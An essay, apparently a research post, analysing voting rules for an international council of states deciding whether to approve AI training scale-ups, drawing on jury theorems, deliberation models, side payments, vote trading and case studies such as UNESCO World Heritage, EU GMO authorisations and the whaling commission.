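The simplest reply is that a state could ask the others what they know, instead of inferring it from the hypothetical case in which its vote matters. Coughlan models this conversation as a straw poll, a non-binding vote before the real one. If all the voters share a standard, they reveal their findings in the poll and everyone knows the total. The nine states would then all vote for approval if at least eight findings were favourable, and the number of votes the treaty required would no longer matter.

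A straw poll works this well because each finding is either favourable or unfavourable. Duggan and Martinelli note that a few rounds of yes-or-no polling can't fully convey more detailed evidence. An institute that found a system well behaved in 400 tests and evasive in three would need to share its results, or at least its estimate of the probability that the system's alignment is adequate.

Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, allow any form of discussion, with public or private messages over any number of rounds, among voters who may differ in both their evidence and their standards. With discussion, every rule short of unanimity (to approve or to refuse) makes the same set of equilibrium outcomes possible, whereas without it the outcomes can differ with the number of votes required.

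The proof relies on the group deciding in discussion what to do and everyone then voting for it. In a group of nine, no single member can change a 9–0 result under a five-vote or an eight-vote rule, so no one has a reason to vote differently. Whether members speak honestly beforehand depends on how their information affects the group's choice, and that doesn't depend on the number of votes required either. Under a unanimity rule, a single member can block the choice, so some outcomes that are possible under the other rules are ruled out.

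The result concerns only which outcomes are possible under each rule, so groups that use different rules could still end up with different outcomes from the same set. The proof also relies on states voting for a decision they oppose because their votes can't stop it. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* identifies this as the central step. Gerardi and Yariv reply that under fairly weak conditions nobody has to vote in a way that could never be to their advantage. The main condition rules out blind partisans, who want one outcome whatever the evidence.

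If councils do behave like this, a 9–0 vote will be weak evidence of what each state found, which is another reason for states to record their estimates before they confer.

### Differing standards make frank discussion harder

Talking solves the problem if states share a standard of proof. If they don't, some have a reason to mislead the others, even though they all want adequate systems approved and inadequate ones refused. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) explain this in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* with an example of three jurors, which is easy to apply to three states.

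Three states each have one finding, and approval needs all three votes. Two strict states want approval only if all three findings are favourable, while a lenient state wants it if at least one is. Suppose the lenient state's own finding is unfavourable and the others will report theirs truthfully. Its report can change the outcome only if both strict states have favourable findings, since otherwise at least one of them will vote no anyway. In that case two of the three findings are favourable, so the lenient state wants approval and does better to claim that its own finding was favourable too. The strict states can work this out, so they have no reason to believe a favourable report from the lenient one.

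In Coughlan's model, no voting rule guarantees honest reporting when the states know each other's standards and those standards differ. Uncertainty about the standards can help, but only if approval doesn't have to be unanimous. Suppose approval needs two of the three votes, and a lenient state doesn't know whether the others are strict or lenient. A false report from the lenient state changes the outcome in two situations. If both of the others are strict and have favourable findings, the false report gets the lenient state the approval it wants. If both are lenient and have unfavourable findings, the false report leads them to approve a system that no state would want to approve, and the lenient state can't stop them because their two votes are enough.

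That second possibility keeps the state honest if it is likely enough. Let *h* be the probability that another state is strict. A lenient state with an unfavourable finding should tell the truth if

((1 − *h*)/*h*)² ≥ *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³).

The mirror-image condition applies to a strict state with a favourable finding. If competence is 0.7, both conditions hold when *h* is between about 43% and 57%. Better evidence widens this range, because a state with an unfavourable finding then has more reason to expect that the others have one too. If another state has a 60% chance of being strict, competence has to be at least 0.74 for both conditions to hold.

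Under unanimity, the lie carries no such risk, because a state that exaggerates the favourable evidence and then learns that everyone else's was bad can still vote no. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that, under unanimity, full honesty in discussion is an equilibrium only if everyone knows that the members would always agree once they had seen all the evidence. If honest discussion is possible under unanimity, it is possible under every other required count, but the reverse is not true.

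The proof covers groups of two, so this problem, unlike pivotal voting, arises even with just the United States and China. Gerardi and Yariv describe a two-player model by Ulrich Doraszelski, Gerardi and Francesco Squintani in which communication still helps, even though only some of the information gets through.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen assume that nobody can check what a speaker says. A council could demand test logs or repeat an experiment, which may make the problem milder than in their model. A state could still hide unfavourable logs, but faking logs would be harder. They also assume that all members agree on which way each piece of evidence points. People tend to see what they hope to see, which may make the problem worse. If states disagree about whether a system's refusal to answer is a sign of safety or of concealment, sharing the transcript won't settle the disagreement.

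There is also an argument for requiring more than a simple majority. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that can keep collecting information until enough members vote to stop. Rules closer to unanimity make the committee deliberate longer and decide more accurately, while impatient members do more damage under simple majority. This seems relevant to AI, where another three months of testing may reveal a good deal. However, Gerardi and Yariv report that Alan Blinder and John Morgan (2000) found no significant difference in decision time between majority and unanimity when groups solved a statistical puzzle and a monetary policy problem. It is unclear whether the model or the experiment better describes a council of governments. A minimum testing period would guard against stopping too soon without giving every member a veto.

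### Do people vote this way?

Feddersen calls his result "an abstract mathematical model and not a claim about how people actually reason". The best evidence on how real people vote comes from laboratory experiments, in which the experimenter knows the right answer and what information each voter saw.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, had groups of three or six people guess which of two jars the experimenter had chosen. One jar held seven red balls and three blue ones, and the other held the reverse. Each participant privately saw the colour of one ball, which pointed to the right jar 70% of the time, and then voted. The two kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, so the standard of proof was one half. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed a unanimous vote to choose the jar that stood for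 conviction. Some groups also held a straw poll before voting.

Without the poll, the theory predicts that under unanimity people will vote to convict against their own ball 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. Participants did so 36% and 48% of the time. They evidently voted strategically, and more so in the larger groups, but in groups of six they did so less often than the theory predicts.

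The shortfall makes wrongful convictions less likely. In the six-person equilibrium, an innocent defendant has a 19% chance of conviction under unanimity. If people whose ball points to innocence vote to convict only 48% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%, even if everyone whose ball points to guilt votes to convict. The chance is about the same when everyone votes according to their evidence and conviction takes four votes. In the experiment, groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction.

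So unanimity might protect against wrongful approval better than the theory implies, because people only partly adjust their votes to it. I would not want a treaty to rely on that, since a foreign ministry with game theorists on its staff may adjust more fully than a student volunteer does.

In the straw polls, people tended to reveal their evidence but not as fully as Coughlan's theory predicts, as Gerardi and Yariv report.

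Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) allowed much freer discussion in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*. Participants in groups of nine again had evidence that was right 70% of the time. The groups decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, and the experimenters varied whether members had common or conflicting interests. In some sessions, participants could exchange messages before voting.

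When people couldn't discuss the decision, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, much as the theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced the differences and improved decisions under every rule. People mostly sent their messages to the whole group and consistently revealed what they had seen, and the messages predicted the group's choice well.

That is more honesty than Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theory predicts. Participants may dislike lying, or may not see how it could help them. Unlike state delegates, they were strangers playing for small sums, with no secrets to protect and no government to answer to. The experiments give good reason to have states talk before they vote, but much weaker reason to expect them to be fully honest.

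### Arranging the vote so that honesty pays

The number of yes votes required should match the standard of proof. When it does, states have a reason to vote on their evidence, and doing so gives accurate results. If the council requires more yes votes for extra safety, states may be tempted to vote yes despite bad test results and rely on others to be cautious. The council should recalculate the number when members join, when testing improves, or when several states are found to rely on the same source.

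States should also pool their evidence before they vote. Each could submit its test results and its estimate of the probability of failure in writing before seeing anyone else's, and the council could then release all the submissions at once and discuss them. The submissions should include logs that other states can check, because states with different standards have a reason to misreport whatever nobody can verify.

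States should set their limits on acceptable risk before they see the evidence, but Austen-Smith and Feddersen's argument is a reason for members not to reveal their leanings before a discussion. A state that knows exactly how strict the others are can work out when a false report would succeed. States could submit their limits under seal, and the council could open them after the evidence is in. This would help only partly, because governments' attitudes to AI risk are often public.

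Two rival powers founding a treaty may refuse any agreement without a veto, and with only two members a veto does little harm to the vote itself. The treaty could still make approval depend on a vote count derived from the standard of proof once membership reaches, say, five. If the founders insist on keeping their vetoes, limiting them to the final policy question would not make the earlier discussion honest, because a state could still overstate the favourable evidence, knowing that it could block the scale-up later if the others' findings turned out badly.

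## What national advantage does to the result

In the voting models so far, every state wanted the council to approve adequate systems and refuse inadequate ones, even if some states demanded more evidence than others. Governments also care about what a scale-up would do for their companies, armed forces and rivals. Suppose approval brings a state a gain *B* if alignment is adequate and a loss *L* if it is not, while refusal is worth zero. If *x* is the probability of adequacy, approval is worth *xB* − (1 − *x*)*L* on average, so the state wants approval when

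*x* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

This is the standard of proof again, but it now depends on what the state itself stands to gain or lose.

A state deciding alone in the nine-state example follows its evidence only if its standard lies between 30% and 70%, meaning that *B*/*L* lies between about 0.43 and 2.33. A state that could gain three times as much as it could lose would vote yes whatever its tests showed. If better tests raised its competence to 0.9, the range would widen to between 0.11 and 9, and the state would follow its evidence. But no test result would lead a state whose *B* is zero or negative to vote yes, since it gains nothing even from a safe system.

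The signs of the two stakes give four kinds of state:

| If the council approves an adequate system | If the council approves an inadequate one | What the state wants |
|---|---|---|
| It gains | It loses | Approval if adequacy is likely enough |
| It loses or gains nothing | It loses | Refusal, whatever the evidence |
| It gains | It gains or loses nothing | Approval, whatever the evidence |
| It loses | It gains | Approval if *in*adequacy is likely enough |

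The last row would fit a country that expected a failure to ruin a rival's leading company and harm almost no one else.

A scale-up tends to widen the leader's advantage, so *B* will often be large for a leading state and negative for a state that is behind. But a leader may prefer refusal if the limit preserves its lead, or if a higher limit would favour a rival with more electricity. A state that is behind may want approval because it expects to copy the results, or because the leader has promised it a share. Forethought, for instance, proposes that countries that stop training frontier models should get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI and a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. That could make *B* positive even for a country with no AI industry.

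Sharing the gains doesn't necessarily make countries' standards for approval more similar. Suppose members of Forethought's project divide a gain of 100 units according to their equity, while a failure would cost each country 10. The United States, with 52% of the equity, would want to approve a system if its alignment were more than 16% likely to be adequate. The other eight founders hold just under 2% each on average, so a typical one would require a likelihood of at least 84%. With evidence that is right 70% of the time, the United States alone would always approve and the typical founder would always refuse, although both would gain from a safe system.

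### Six fixed votes out of nine

Suppose four of the nine states always approve, two always refuse, and the other three vote according to their evidence, which is right 70% of the time.

| Required count | Inadequate systems approved | Adequate systems approved | Inadequate approved if all nine follow their evidence | Adequate approved if all nine follow their evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 97% | 9.9% | 90% |
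| 6 | 22% | 78% | 2.5% | 73% |
| 7 | 3% | 34% | 0.43% | 46% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 20% |

Under a simple majority, the four supporters need only one more vote, so the council approves an inadequate system if even one of the other three states misjudges it. If half of all proposals are adequate, the council is right 66% of the time, less often than any one of those three states would be alone. Requiring six votes leaves the decision to a majority of the three, and requiring seven means all three must vote to approve. Requiring eight lets the two opponents block everything.

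Fixed votes also change what a result means. A 5–4 vote in favour now implies one favourable finding and two unfavourable ones, so adequacy is only 30% likely. The same vote would make it 70% likely if all nine states had followed their evidence. In general, if *y* states always approve and *z* always refuse, then *k* yes votes give

odds of adequacy = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*k* − *n* − *y* + *z*),

starting from even odds. If the states that always approve outnumber those that always refuse by two, the council needs one more yes vote to be equally confident.

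Requiring more votes for approval can't replace the evidence that the six fixed votes don't provide. Three favourable findings make adequacy at most 92.7% likely, so a council that requires a 99% probability of adequacy should never approve. If a wrongful approval is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a seven-vote rule would do more than three times as much harm as refusing everything.

The three honest states may also stop voting according to their evidence once they know how the others vote. Under a simple majority, if they consider both errors equally bad, two of them could always vote no. The fixed votes would then split four to four, and the third state's evidence would decide, which would raise the council's accuracy from 66% to 70%. If the three had a standard of 0.99, all three would always vote no. An outsider would see four states that always vote yes and five that always vote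 no, and couldn't tell from the votes which of the five were honest.

### When large electorates still get it right

The same fixed votes would do less damage in a very large electorate. With the same proportions, about 68% of members would vote yes if alignment were adequate and 54% if it were not. A two-thirds rule would approve nearly every adequate system and almost no inadequate one, but a simple majority would approve nearly every system, adequate or not.

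*Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1997) gives the general result that a large election almost always picks the option that would win if everyone knew all the private information, even if voters differ in how much evidence they demand and vote strategically. Voters with very low or very high standards ignore their evidence, which leaves the decision to those in between. Even if these are a tiny share of the electorate, they can still pool a lot of evidence when several million people vote, but among nine states there might be none in between.

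Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that in such an election, an option will almost certainly get very close to the share of the vote it needs to win. A narrow result therefore doesn't mean that the evidence was evenly balanced.

The result also generally fails if voters don't know how preferences are distributed. Suppose the two blocs in the large electorate might be reversed, with two ninths always approving and four ninths always refusing. The yes vote would then be about 46% if alignment were adequate and 32% if it were not. A council that didn't know which bloc was larger couldn't choose a threshold that worked in both cases, because inadequate alignment with the original blocs would produce a higher yes vote (54%) than adequate alignment with the blocs reversed (46%). This problem is realistic because governments have reasons to hide how much they expect to gain.

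### Evidence that divides the voters

Information can also get lost when the same news moves voters in opposite directions. A good safety test should make most states more willing to approve a system, but it would put off a state that hoped the system would fail. *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Bhattacharya, 2013) gives the condition for large elections to produce the result informed voters would choose. For any given change in belief, a randomly chosen voter must be more likely to switch towards one option than away from it. If preferences violate this condition, many voting rules have equilibria that probably give a different result.

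Voters with opposed interests can prevent the majority from getting the result it wants even when they are a minority. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, consider a large group in which most members want approval only if one fact is true and the rest want it only if the fact is false. Each side can coordinate its votes. If the larger side's evidence is right 70% of the time, then 70% of its members vote yes when approval is in their interest. The smaller side can all vote no, so the larger side is sure to win only if its yes votes are more than half of the total, which requires it to make up more than 71% of the group. With evidence that is right 90% of the time, 56% would be enough.

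Below the threshold, majority voting has no stable outcome, because members of one side or the other can always do better by changing their votes together. Deng and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, no other mechanism that treats members alike can reliably give the larger side what it would want if it knew the truth. If the evidence identifies one state of the world more reliably than the other, the threshold can be lowered by a mechanism that asks members for their interests and evidence and then chooses on the larger side's behalf. In the paper's example, the threshold falls only from 83% to 80%.

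A majority of voters can even end up with the option they would reject if they knew the facts. *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey, 2005) models an election with voters who always support one option and two groups who would want opposite options if they knew the facts. In one example, only a tenth of voters know the facts. If everyone did, 64% would prefer the same option, yet the other option wins with 50.07% of the votes cast. The 64% includes 34% whose preference depends on the facts, and most of them vote for the other option because they don't know the facts.

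Kim and Fey show that as many as two thirds of the electorate can be dissatisfied in this way, though only in the less likely state of the world. This can't happen if enough voters are informed, or if the voters who never change their minds are split evenly enough between the two options. In the example above, raising the informed share from 10% to 15% would be enough to prevent it. A council whose members could all run good tests would therefore be less at risk than a public electorate, at least if the opposing groups were no larger.

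### Not knowing who will gain

Sometimes governments can't tell which of them a scale-up would favour. A higher limit might mainly help countries with the most chips, or it might produce techniques that let everyone else catch up. Bhattacharya (2023), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections*, gives the example of a country that votes on free trade without knowing whether its farms or its factories will benefit. In one equilibrium, the vote gives the result that fully informed voters would produce, but in two others the status quo always wins.

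In one kind of failure, opposed groups vote as blocs and almost nobody uses evidence. In the other, only people with extreme interests respond to evidence, and because they respond in opposite ways, their votes cancel out. Bhattacharya suggests that such failures may help explain why Australian voters have approved only 8 of 44 proposed constitutional amendments, though many of the other 36 may simply have been unpopular. In an AI council, the status quo would be the existing limit, so members unsure who would gain from changing it could vote to keep it even when most would benefit from the change.

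A state may also become suspicious of a proposal because a rival supports it. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* shows that this can be rational even when the proposal would benefit most voters. In Ali, Mihm and Siga's (2025) example, two of three voters gain 2 each from a policy and the third loses 3. Each is equally likely to be the loser, so each voter's expected gain is one third. Each voter also has a small chance of learning whether they would win or lose.

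Suppose uninformed voters all vote no. One of them, Ann, can change the outcome only if exactly one of the other two votes yes, and that person must have learned that they would gain. That leaves one winner and one loser, and Ann is about equally likely to be either. In that case the policy is worth about −0.5 to her, so she votes no. If each voter has a 10% chance of being informed, the group adopts the policy only 1% of the time. Uninformed voters vote yes in another equilibrium, but nothing guarantees that they will settle on that one.

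Ali and colleagues find that information about who is first in line to gain can produce this suspicion, but information only about the total number of winners can't. A test of whether a system would escape human control is mostly evidence about everyone's prospects. A secret forecast of whose industry would dominate is closer to the kind of information that produces suspicion, and a state that suspects its rivals have such a forecast may treat their yes votes as bad news. Fixing each country's share of the gains before the vote would remove some of this suspicion.

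### Does a shared catastrophe make states vote like jurors?

National advantage matters less, but still matters, when a system that escaped control would threaten every country. If everyone would suffer a large loss and refusal kept everyone safe, no state would want to approve a system it knew to be inadequate. No state would then always approve or hope for a failure, but some states that are behind in AI could still always refuse, because even a safe system can leave them worse off.

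Suppose the four states that always approved now voted according to their evidence, and only the two opponents still voted by national interest, always refusing. A simple majority would then approve 2.9% of inadequate systems, down from 66%, and 65% of adequate ones, down from 97%.

States would still have different standards even if a catastrophe cost them all the same. If it would cost each state 1,000 units and a safe system would bring the leader 100 and a laggard 10, the leader's standard is 91% and the laggard's 99%. In the nine-state example, the leader would want approval to need six votes and the laggard would want eight. Making the catastrophe worse raises both standards, but the laggard still demands odds of adequacy ten times as high as the leader does. They would agree only if the loss were so large that even a unanimous vote would satisfy neither of them.

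States may also disagree, before they see any results, about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose three governments all have a standard of 99%, but initially put the probability of adequacy at 95%, 50% and 5%. The first would want six of the nine votes, the second eight and the third all nine. Even with identical stakes and complete goodwill, they could be unable to agree on a rule. A government that wanted the scale-up for other reasons could also pretend to be optimistic, since nobody can easily check its initial estimate.

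The argument weakens further if refusal isn't safe. A leader may fear that a rival will train a similar system secretly, or that a country outside the agreement will overtake it. If refusal would cost a state *R*, the state wants approval when

*x* > (*L* − *R*)/(*L* + *B*).

With a loss of 1,000 and a gain of 100, a cost of refusal of 500 lowers the leader's standard from 91% to 45%. If the leader expected refusal to be as bad as the catastrophe, it would approve whatever the evidence, though it might still be terrified of the system. Inspections that stop rivals from cheating would reduce *R*, so a state's vote would depend more on the evidence about alignment. The prospect of a shared catastrophe can make states behave much like jurors only if the agreement makes refusal reasonably safe.

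### Why a correct verdict may not be enough

A council also needs members to obey its decisions even when they voted the other way. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that all existing voting systems are unsatisfactory because it is hard to allow efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests. Posner and Sykes describe a trade-off, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough review based partly on conversations with language models. Requiring more votes makes agreement harder to reach but makes a majority less likely to exploit a minority.

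A state that fears exploitation may never join. Forethought's overview gives the example of the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining and failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting. The right to leave may reassure weaker states. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where decisions didn't have to be unanimous. But a state that left an AI agreement could train whatever AI systems it liked.

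Even members that intend to stay may ignore a vote they lose. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models members voting on a series of joint actions, each of which works only if everyone takes part. Members don't know in advance which future actions will suit them. A member that loses a vote complies only if continued cooperation is worth more to it than what it would gain by defecting.

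Suppose an action brings each of nine members a benefit of 1, but costs supporters 0.6 and opponents 1.6. Each supporter then gains 0.4 and each opponent loses 0.6. Each member is equally likely to support or oppose the action. With six supporters the group gains 0.6, but with five it loses 0.4, so the best rule requires six votes. That rule is worth 37.5 times as much to a member as unanimity, because all nine will rarely be in favour. But an opponent can avoid its loss of 0.6 by not taking part, so the six-vote rule will hold only if members value the next decision at least 95% as much as the current one.

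If they value it less than that, unanimity is the best rule that members will obey. Requiring eight votes wouldn't solve the problem, because the one opponent would still save 0.6 by defecting. Maggi and Morelli conclude that majority rule is more likely to last if governments are stable, make decisions together often and tend to have the same preferences. They also show why an organisation might require unanimity for sensitive matters and a majority for technical ones, as the European Union often does.

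Votes on scale-ups would be rare and important, which favours a unanimity rule. A state that expected a scale-up to give it a permanent lead might also care little about losing future cooperation. But unanimity usually pools evidence poorly in a larger council, so the rule members will obey may not be the most accurate one.

Maggi and Morelli's argument only partly applies to a cap on training. In their model, nothing happens if a proposal fails, so nobody has to enforce the result. If an AI council refused a scale-up, the state that wanted it could still train the system in secret. Unanimity lets opponents veto a scale-up but gives supporters no reason to respect the veto. A bargain can give them a reason, for example by offering the leader something valuable in return for waiting.

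### Side payments and traded votes

Payments can persuade a state to support a scale-up that would otherwise harm it, but they also change how its vote depends on the evidence. If the state receives *T* whenever the council approves, it wants approval when

*x* > (*L* − *T*)/(*L* + *B*).

A laggard that would lose 10 units from an inadequate system and 1 from an adequate one always refuses without payment. Suppose it decides alone, with a competence of 0.7 and even starting odds. If supporters promise it between 3.7 and 7.3 units for approval, it will follow its evidence. If they promise more, it will approve regardless of what its tests show.

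They could instead promise the laggard a share that it receives only if the system works without a listed failure. The laggard would then vote according to its evidence for any share between 5.3 and 24.3 units, so a generous offer would be much less likely to make it vote yes regardless of the evidence. The difficulty is deciding how long the system must work before the laggard collects its share. A short waiting period would reward states for approving systems that failed later.

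Maggi and Morelli point out that payments create another problem, because a member that favours a proposal may vote no in the hope of compensation. They find that payments make majority rule sustainable in more cases but can't fully solve the enforcement problem, because members may also refuse to pay. A veto makes holding out more profitable, since the others can't proceed without the state that has it.

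States can trade votes as well as money. One might support a scale-up in return for help with climate policy or a trade dispute. If the members disagree only about national advantage, such a trade can benefit both sides, because each gives way on the matter it cares about less. The trade does more harm when the vote is supposed to provide evidence about whether alignment is adequate, because it removes an independent judgment.

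Suppose one of the three evidence-following states sells its vote to the four supporters, and approval needs six votes. Wrongful approvals rise from 22% to 51%, while approvals of adequate systems rise from 78% to 91%. If the seller's possible gain and loss are equal, the trade leaves it worse off by only about 8% of that loss on average, so it might accept quite a small payment. The other states face the extra risk but get nothing for it. Eldar argues in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* that poor countries have more reason to sell, because a given payment is usually worth more to them than to a wealthy country. Eldar also cites evidence of countries trading votes on matters as serious as the use of force.

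Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting as a theoretical way to account for how strongly members feel. Members buy votes, and the total cost is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 unit and ten cost 100. A state with ten times as much at stake would buy about ten times as many votes. This could help a council decide how to distribute gains or how much risk to accept. It wouldn't make a factual judgment more accurate, because a government that was confidently wrong about a system's safety would buy as many votes as one that was right. Posner and Sykes think the method may be too unusual to adopt soon.

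### What a bargained yes shows

If a state would vote yes whether or not alignment was adequate, its vote is not evidence of safety, and neither is a 9–0 result made up of such votes.

Some bargained votes do contain a little evidence. If the laggard in the payment example accepts 6 units for its support, it must think adequacy is more than 44% likely, since otherwise it would expect to lose from approval. Anyone who knew its stakes could work this out, but 44% is far below the confidence that a strict council needs. A refusal of 8 units might reveal more, because it would suggest that the laggard thought adequacy was less than 22% likely, though the laggard could also be holding out for 9.

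A yes vote won through bargaining is better evidence that states accept the terms and expect to benefit from them, which gives them a reason to keep to the agreement. That can justify concessions, especially if the alternative is a race outside any treaty. But the council should get its estimate of the risk before bargaining starts, and no later concession should change that estimate.

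## Recognising interest votes in the record

Governments rarely admit to voting for advantage, so an auditor usually has to infer it from a pattern of votes. The auditor can compare a state's votes with what independent experts advised beforehand, with what the state stood to gain, and with how it voted when it had nothing at stake. Honest disagreement can look like self-interest in all of these comparisons, especially when a state benefits from the position it sincerely holds.

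### How much the comparisons can separate

A vote against expert advice is by itself weak evidence that a state voted out of national interest. If an expert panel is right 90% of the time, an honest state is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the state will disagree with the panel on 34% of proposals.

Repeated disagreement in one direction is more suspicious. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a state is equally likely to follow its evidence or to approve everything because it gains from every scale-up. If the state votes yes on a proposal that the panel considers inadequate, the probability that it approves everything rises to 75%, and after three such votes it is 96%. But this calculation allows for only two kinds of state. A government with a very low standard of proof would also approve everything, possibly in good faith.

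Measuring the stake doesn't solve this problem. A country with large AI companies has more to gain from a scale-up, but it probably also has better testers, so it may vote differently because it knows more. A country's interest can also be unclear. Mühlböck, in *National Governments' Internal Quarrels at the EU Level*, cites the turmoil in the German government after its agriculture minister supported EU authorisation of the weedkiller glyphosate. The "national" position depended on who in the government defined it.

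The most useful comparison is between votes by the same state with and without a stake. Suppose two states each vote on 20 proposals that the experts consider adequate:

| Yes votes | No stake in the proposal | Would lose from approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious state | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Self-interested state | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Both states reject most of the proposals that would hurt them, but the cautious state is just as strict when it has nothing to lose. If the stake made no difference to the second state, a gap this large in its rejection rates would still arise by chance about 2% of the time. With half as many votes and the same proportions (4 of 5 and 1 of 5), it would arise 21% of the time. A council that voted once a year could need a couple of decades to tell clearly whether one member was voting its interest.

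Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that a government was lying, because a government that had deceived itself would vote the same way. Its vote is poor evidence about alignment in either case, but outside reviewers have a better chance of persuading a government that sincerely believes its own position.

### When states overrule their experts

UNESCO's World Heritage Committee resembles a council with technical advisers. Expert bodies assess each site that a country nominates, and 21 member states then decide. The experts can advise the committee to list the site, refer it back for more information, defer it for substantial revision, or reject it. *The politicization of UNESCO World Heritage decision making*, by Bertacchini, Liuzza and colleagues, compares this advice with the committee's decisions on 290 nominations from 2003 to 2012.

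| Experts' advice | Nominations | Committee listed the site | Committee gave a better result than advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 159 | 154 (97%) | not possible |
| Refer back | 31 | 25 (81%) | 25 (81%) |
| Defer | 80 | 33 (41%) | 52 (65%) |
| Reject | 20 | 1 (5%) | 12 (60%) |

The committee departed from the advice 96 times, and 89 of those departures favoured the nominating country. Three of the seven that went against the nominating country concerned nominations by Israel. Honest disagreement would normally go in both directions, unless the experts were consistently too strict.

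When the experts recommended listing, the committee almost always agreed, but the nominating country also wanted the listing and other members had little reason to object. When the advice went against the nominating country, the committee softened it 68% of the time. A high overall rate of agreement with experts therefore doesn't show that states defer to them, so an auditor should look at the cases in which expert advice conflicts with a state's interest.

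Bertacchini and colleagues then asked which of the 131 less favourable recommendations the committee improved. A nominating country that sat on the committee was about 15 percentage points more likely to get a better result, and one with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council was about 16 points more likely, but neither effect held in all their checks. The size of a country's delegation and its dependence on tourism were more reliable predictors, while its income and population made no significant difference.

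Cultural sites were about 30 points more likely than natural ones to get a better result than the experts advised. Bertacchini and colleagues attribute this to the more subjective criteria for cultural heritage. A council that left "adequate" vague would probably give its members similar latitude.

There are innocent explanations for some of this. A large delegation might lobby harder, but it might also bring information that the experts had asked for. The experts could have been biased, although the only political or economic factor that predicted their advice was income per head. Bertacchini and colleagues think this is because richer countries protect their sites and prepare their nominations better.

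The committee usually decides by consensus and rarely takes a formal vote, so Bertacchini and colleagues also studied 1,790 statements that members made about nominations. On sites that the experts had not fully endorsed, members were more likely to support countries that voted like them in the UN General Assembly. But they were about nine points less likely to argue for a better result for a country in their own regional group. Trade ties mattered in only some versions of the analysis. Someone who tested only one measure of closeness could therefore have concluded either that members favoured their friends or that they didn't.

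The council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also decide by consensus. Unless each member had to record a position and give reasons, an auditor might not know which members had supported a scale-up and which had just kept quiet.

### Fixed votes on genetically modified crops

EU governments vote on whether to authorise genetically modified crops after the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has assessed them. *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) covers 118 ballots held from 2003 to 2015, all after EFSA had given a favourable opinion. Sixty-one took place in a committee of national experts and 57 at a higher political level. Approval needed a weighted supermajority, which governments reached once in the expert committee and never at the higher level.

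At that higher level, the Netherlands always voted for authorisation and Austria always voted against it. Smart and colleagues predicted votes from the country alone and got a fit of 0.44, on a scale where 0 is a useless model and 1 is a perfect one. Adding the year, the type of crop, its modified traits, its intended use and the home of its developer raised the fit only to 0.47.

These look like the fixed votes in the previous section's model. But every crop in the sample had already received a favourable opinion, and an honest government with a steady standard of proof might also vote the same way each time if the evidence hardly changed. The World Heritage data are more useful here because the experts' advice ranged from listing to rejection.

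Commercial advantage alone does not explain the votes either. Smart and colleagues found no robust evidence that governments favoured European developers over foreign ones. Governments were also more willing to approve a carnation with altered petals than food crops, which suggests that some considered the risk.

Mühlböck and Tosun (2018) analysed ministers' votes on every authorisation request put to them between 2004 and 2014, and found that national public opinion, party politics, and structural and sectoral interests all had a significant effect. The measures in an earlier version of the work, which Smart and colleagues summarise, included public fear of genetically modified organisms, agriculture's share of employment and the share of organic farming.

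Votes driven by public fear are difficult to classify. A minister who votes no because voters are frightened is not seeking an advantage over other countries, but isn't making an independent judgment of safety either. The influence of the minister's party also complicates the idea of a single national interest, since a country's vote can change with the party of its minister while its farms and the scientific evidence stay the same.

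Some opponents may have listened carefully to the experts. In February 2014, 19 governments opposed a modified maize called 1507. According to Agence Europe's *Despite overwhelming political opposition of Council, TC 1507 will be cultivated* (2014), EFSA's scientists had pointed out its risks to butterflies and moths. A researcher who recorded EFSA's opinion only as "favourable" would conclude that a government that took those risks seriously had ignored the science.

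### Aid and the whaling vote

Payments can be easier to trace than opinions. The International Whaling Commission has banned commercial whaling since 1986, and lifting the ban would take three quarters of the votes. Any country can join for a modest fee, every member has one vote, and the votes are public. Japan led the pro-whaling members until it left the commission in 2019, while Britain, France and the United States opposed whaling.

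*Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations* (Dippel, 2015) compared members' votes on whaling from 1991 to 2006 with the aid they received from Japan and three other donors. A country that opened up to the world might attract more aid from all four for reasons unrelated to whaling. If Japan gave more to a country that began voting for whaling while the other three gave less, that would be stronger evidence of a link between aid and votes.

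Dippel found that, with the full set of controls, voting with the whaling side was associated with about $10.70 more Japanese aid per inhabitant each year, and about $8.20 less from each opposing donor on average. These are large changes, because the average developing country received only about $7 per inhabitant from Japan. Five small Caribbean islands supplied most of the observations behind the Japanese result. In some tests that measured proportional changes instead of dollars, the increase in Japanese aid was not statistically significant.

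The timing also suggests a reward from Japan. Its aid to a country didn't change before that country joined the whaling side, but rose by about $9 per inhabitant after one year and by another $9 after two, then stayed there. For a country of 70,000 people, roughly the size of Dominica, that comes to about $1.3 million a year, a low price for a vote that counts as much as that of the United States.

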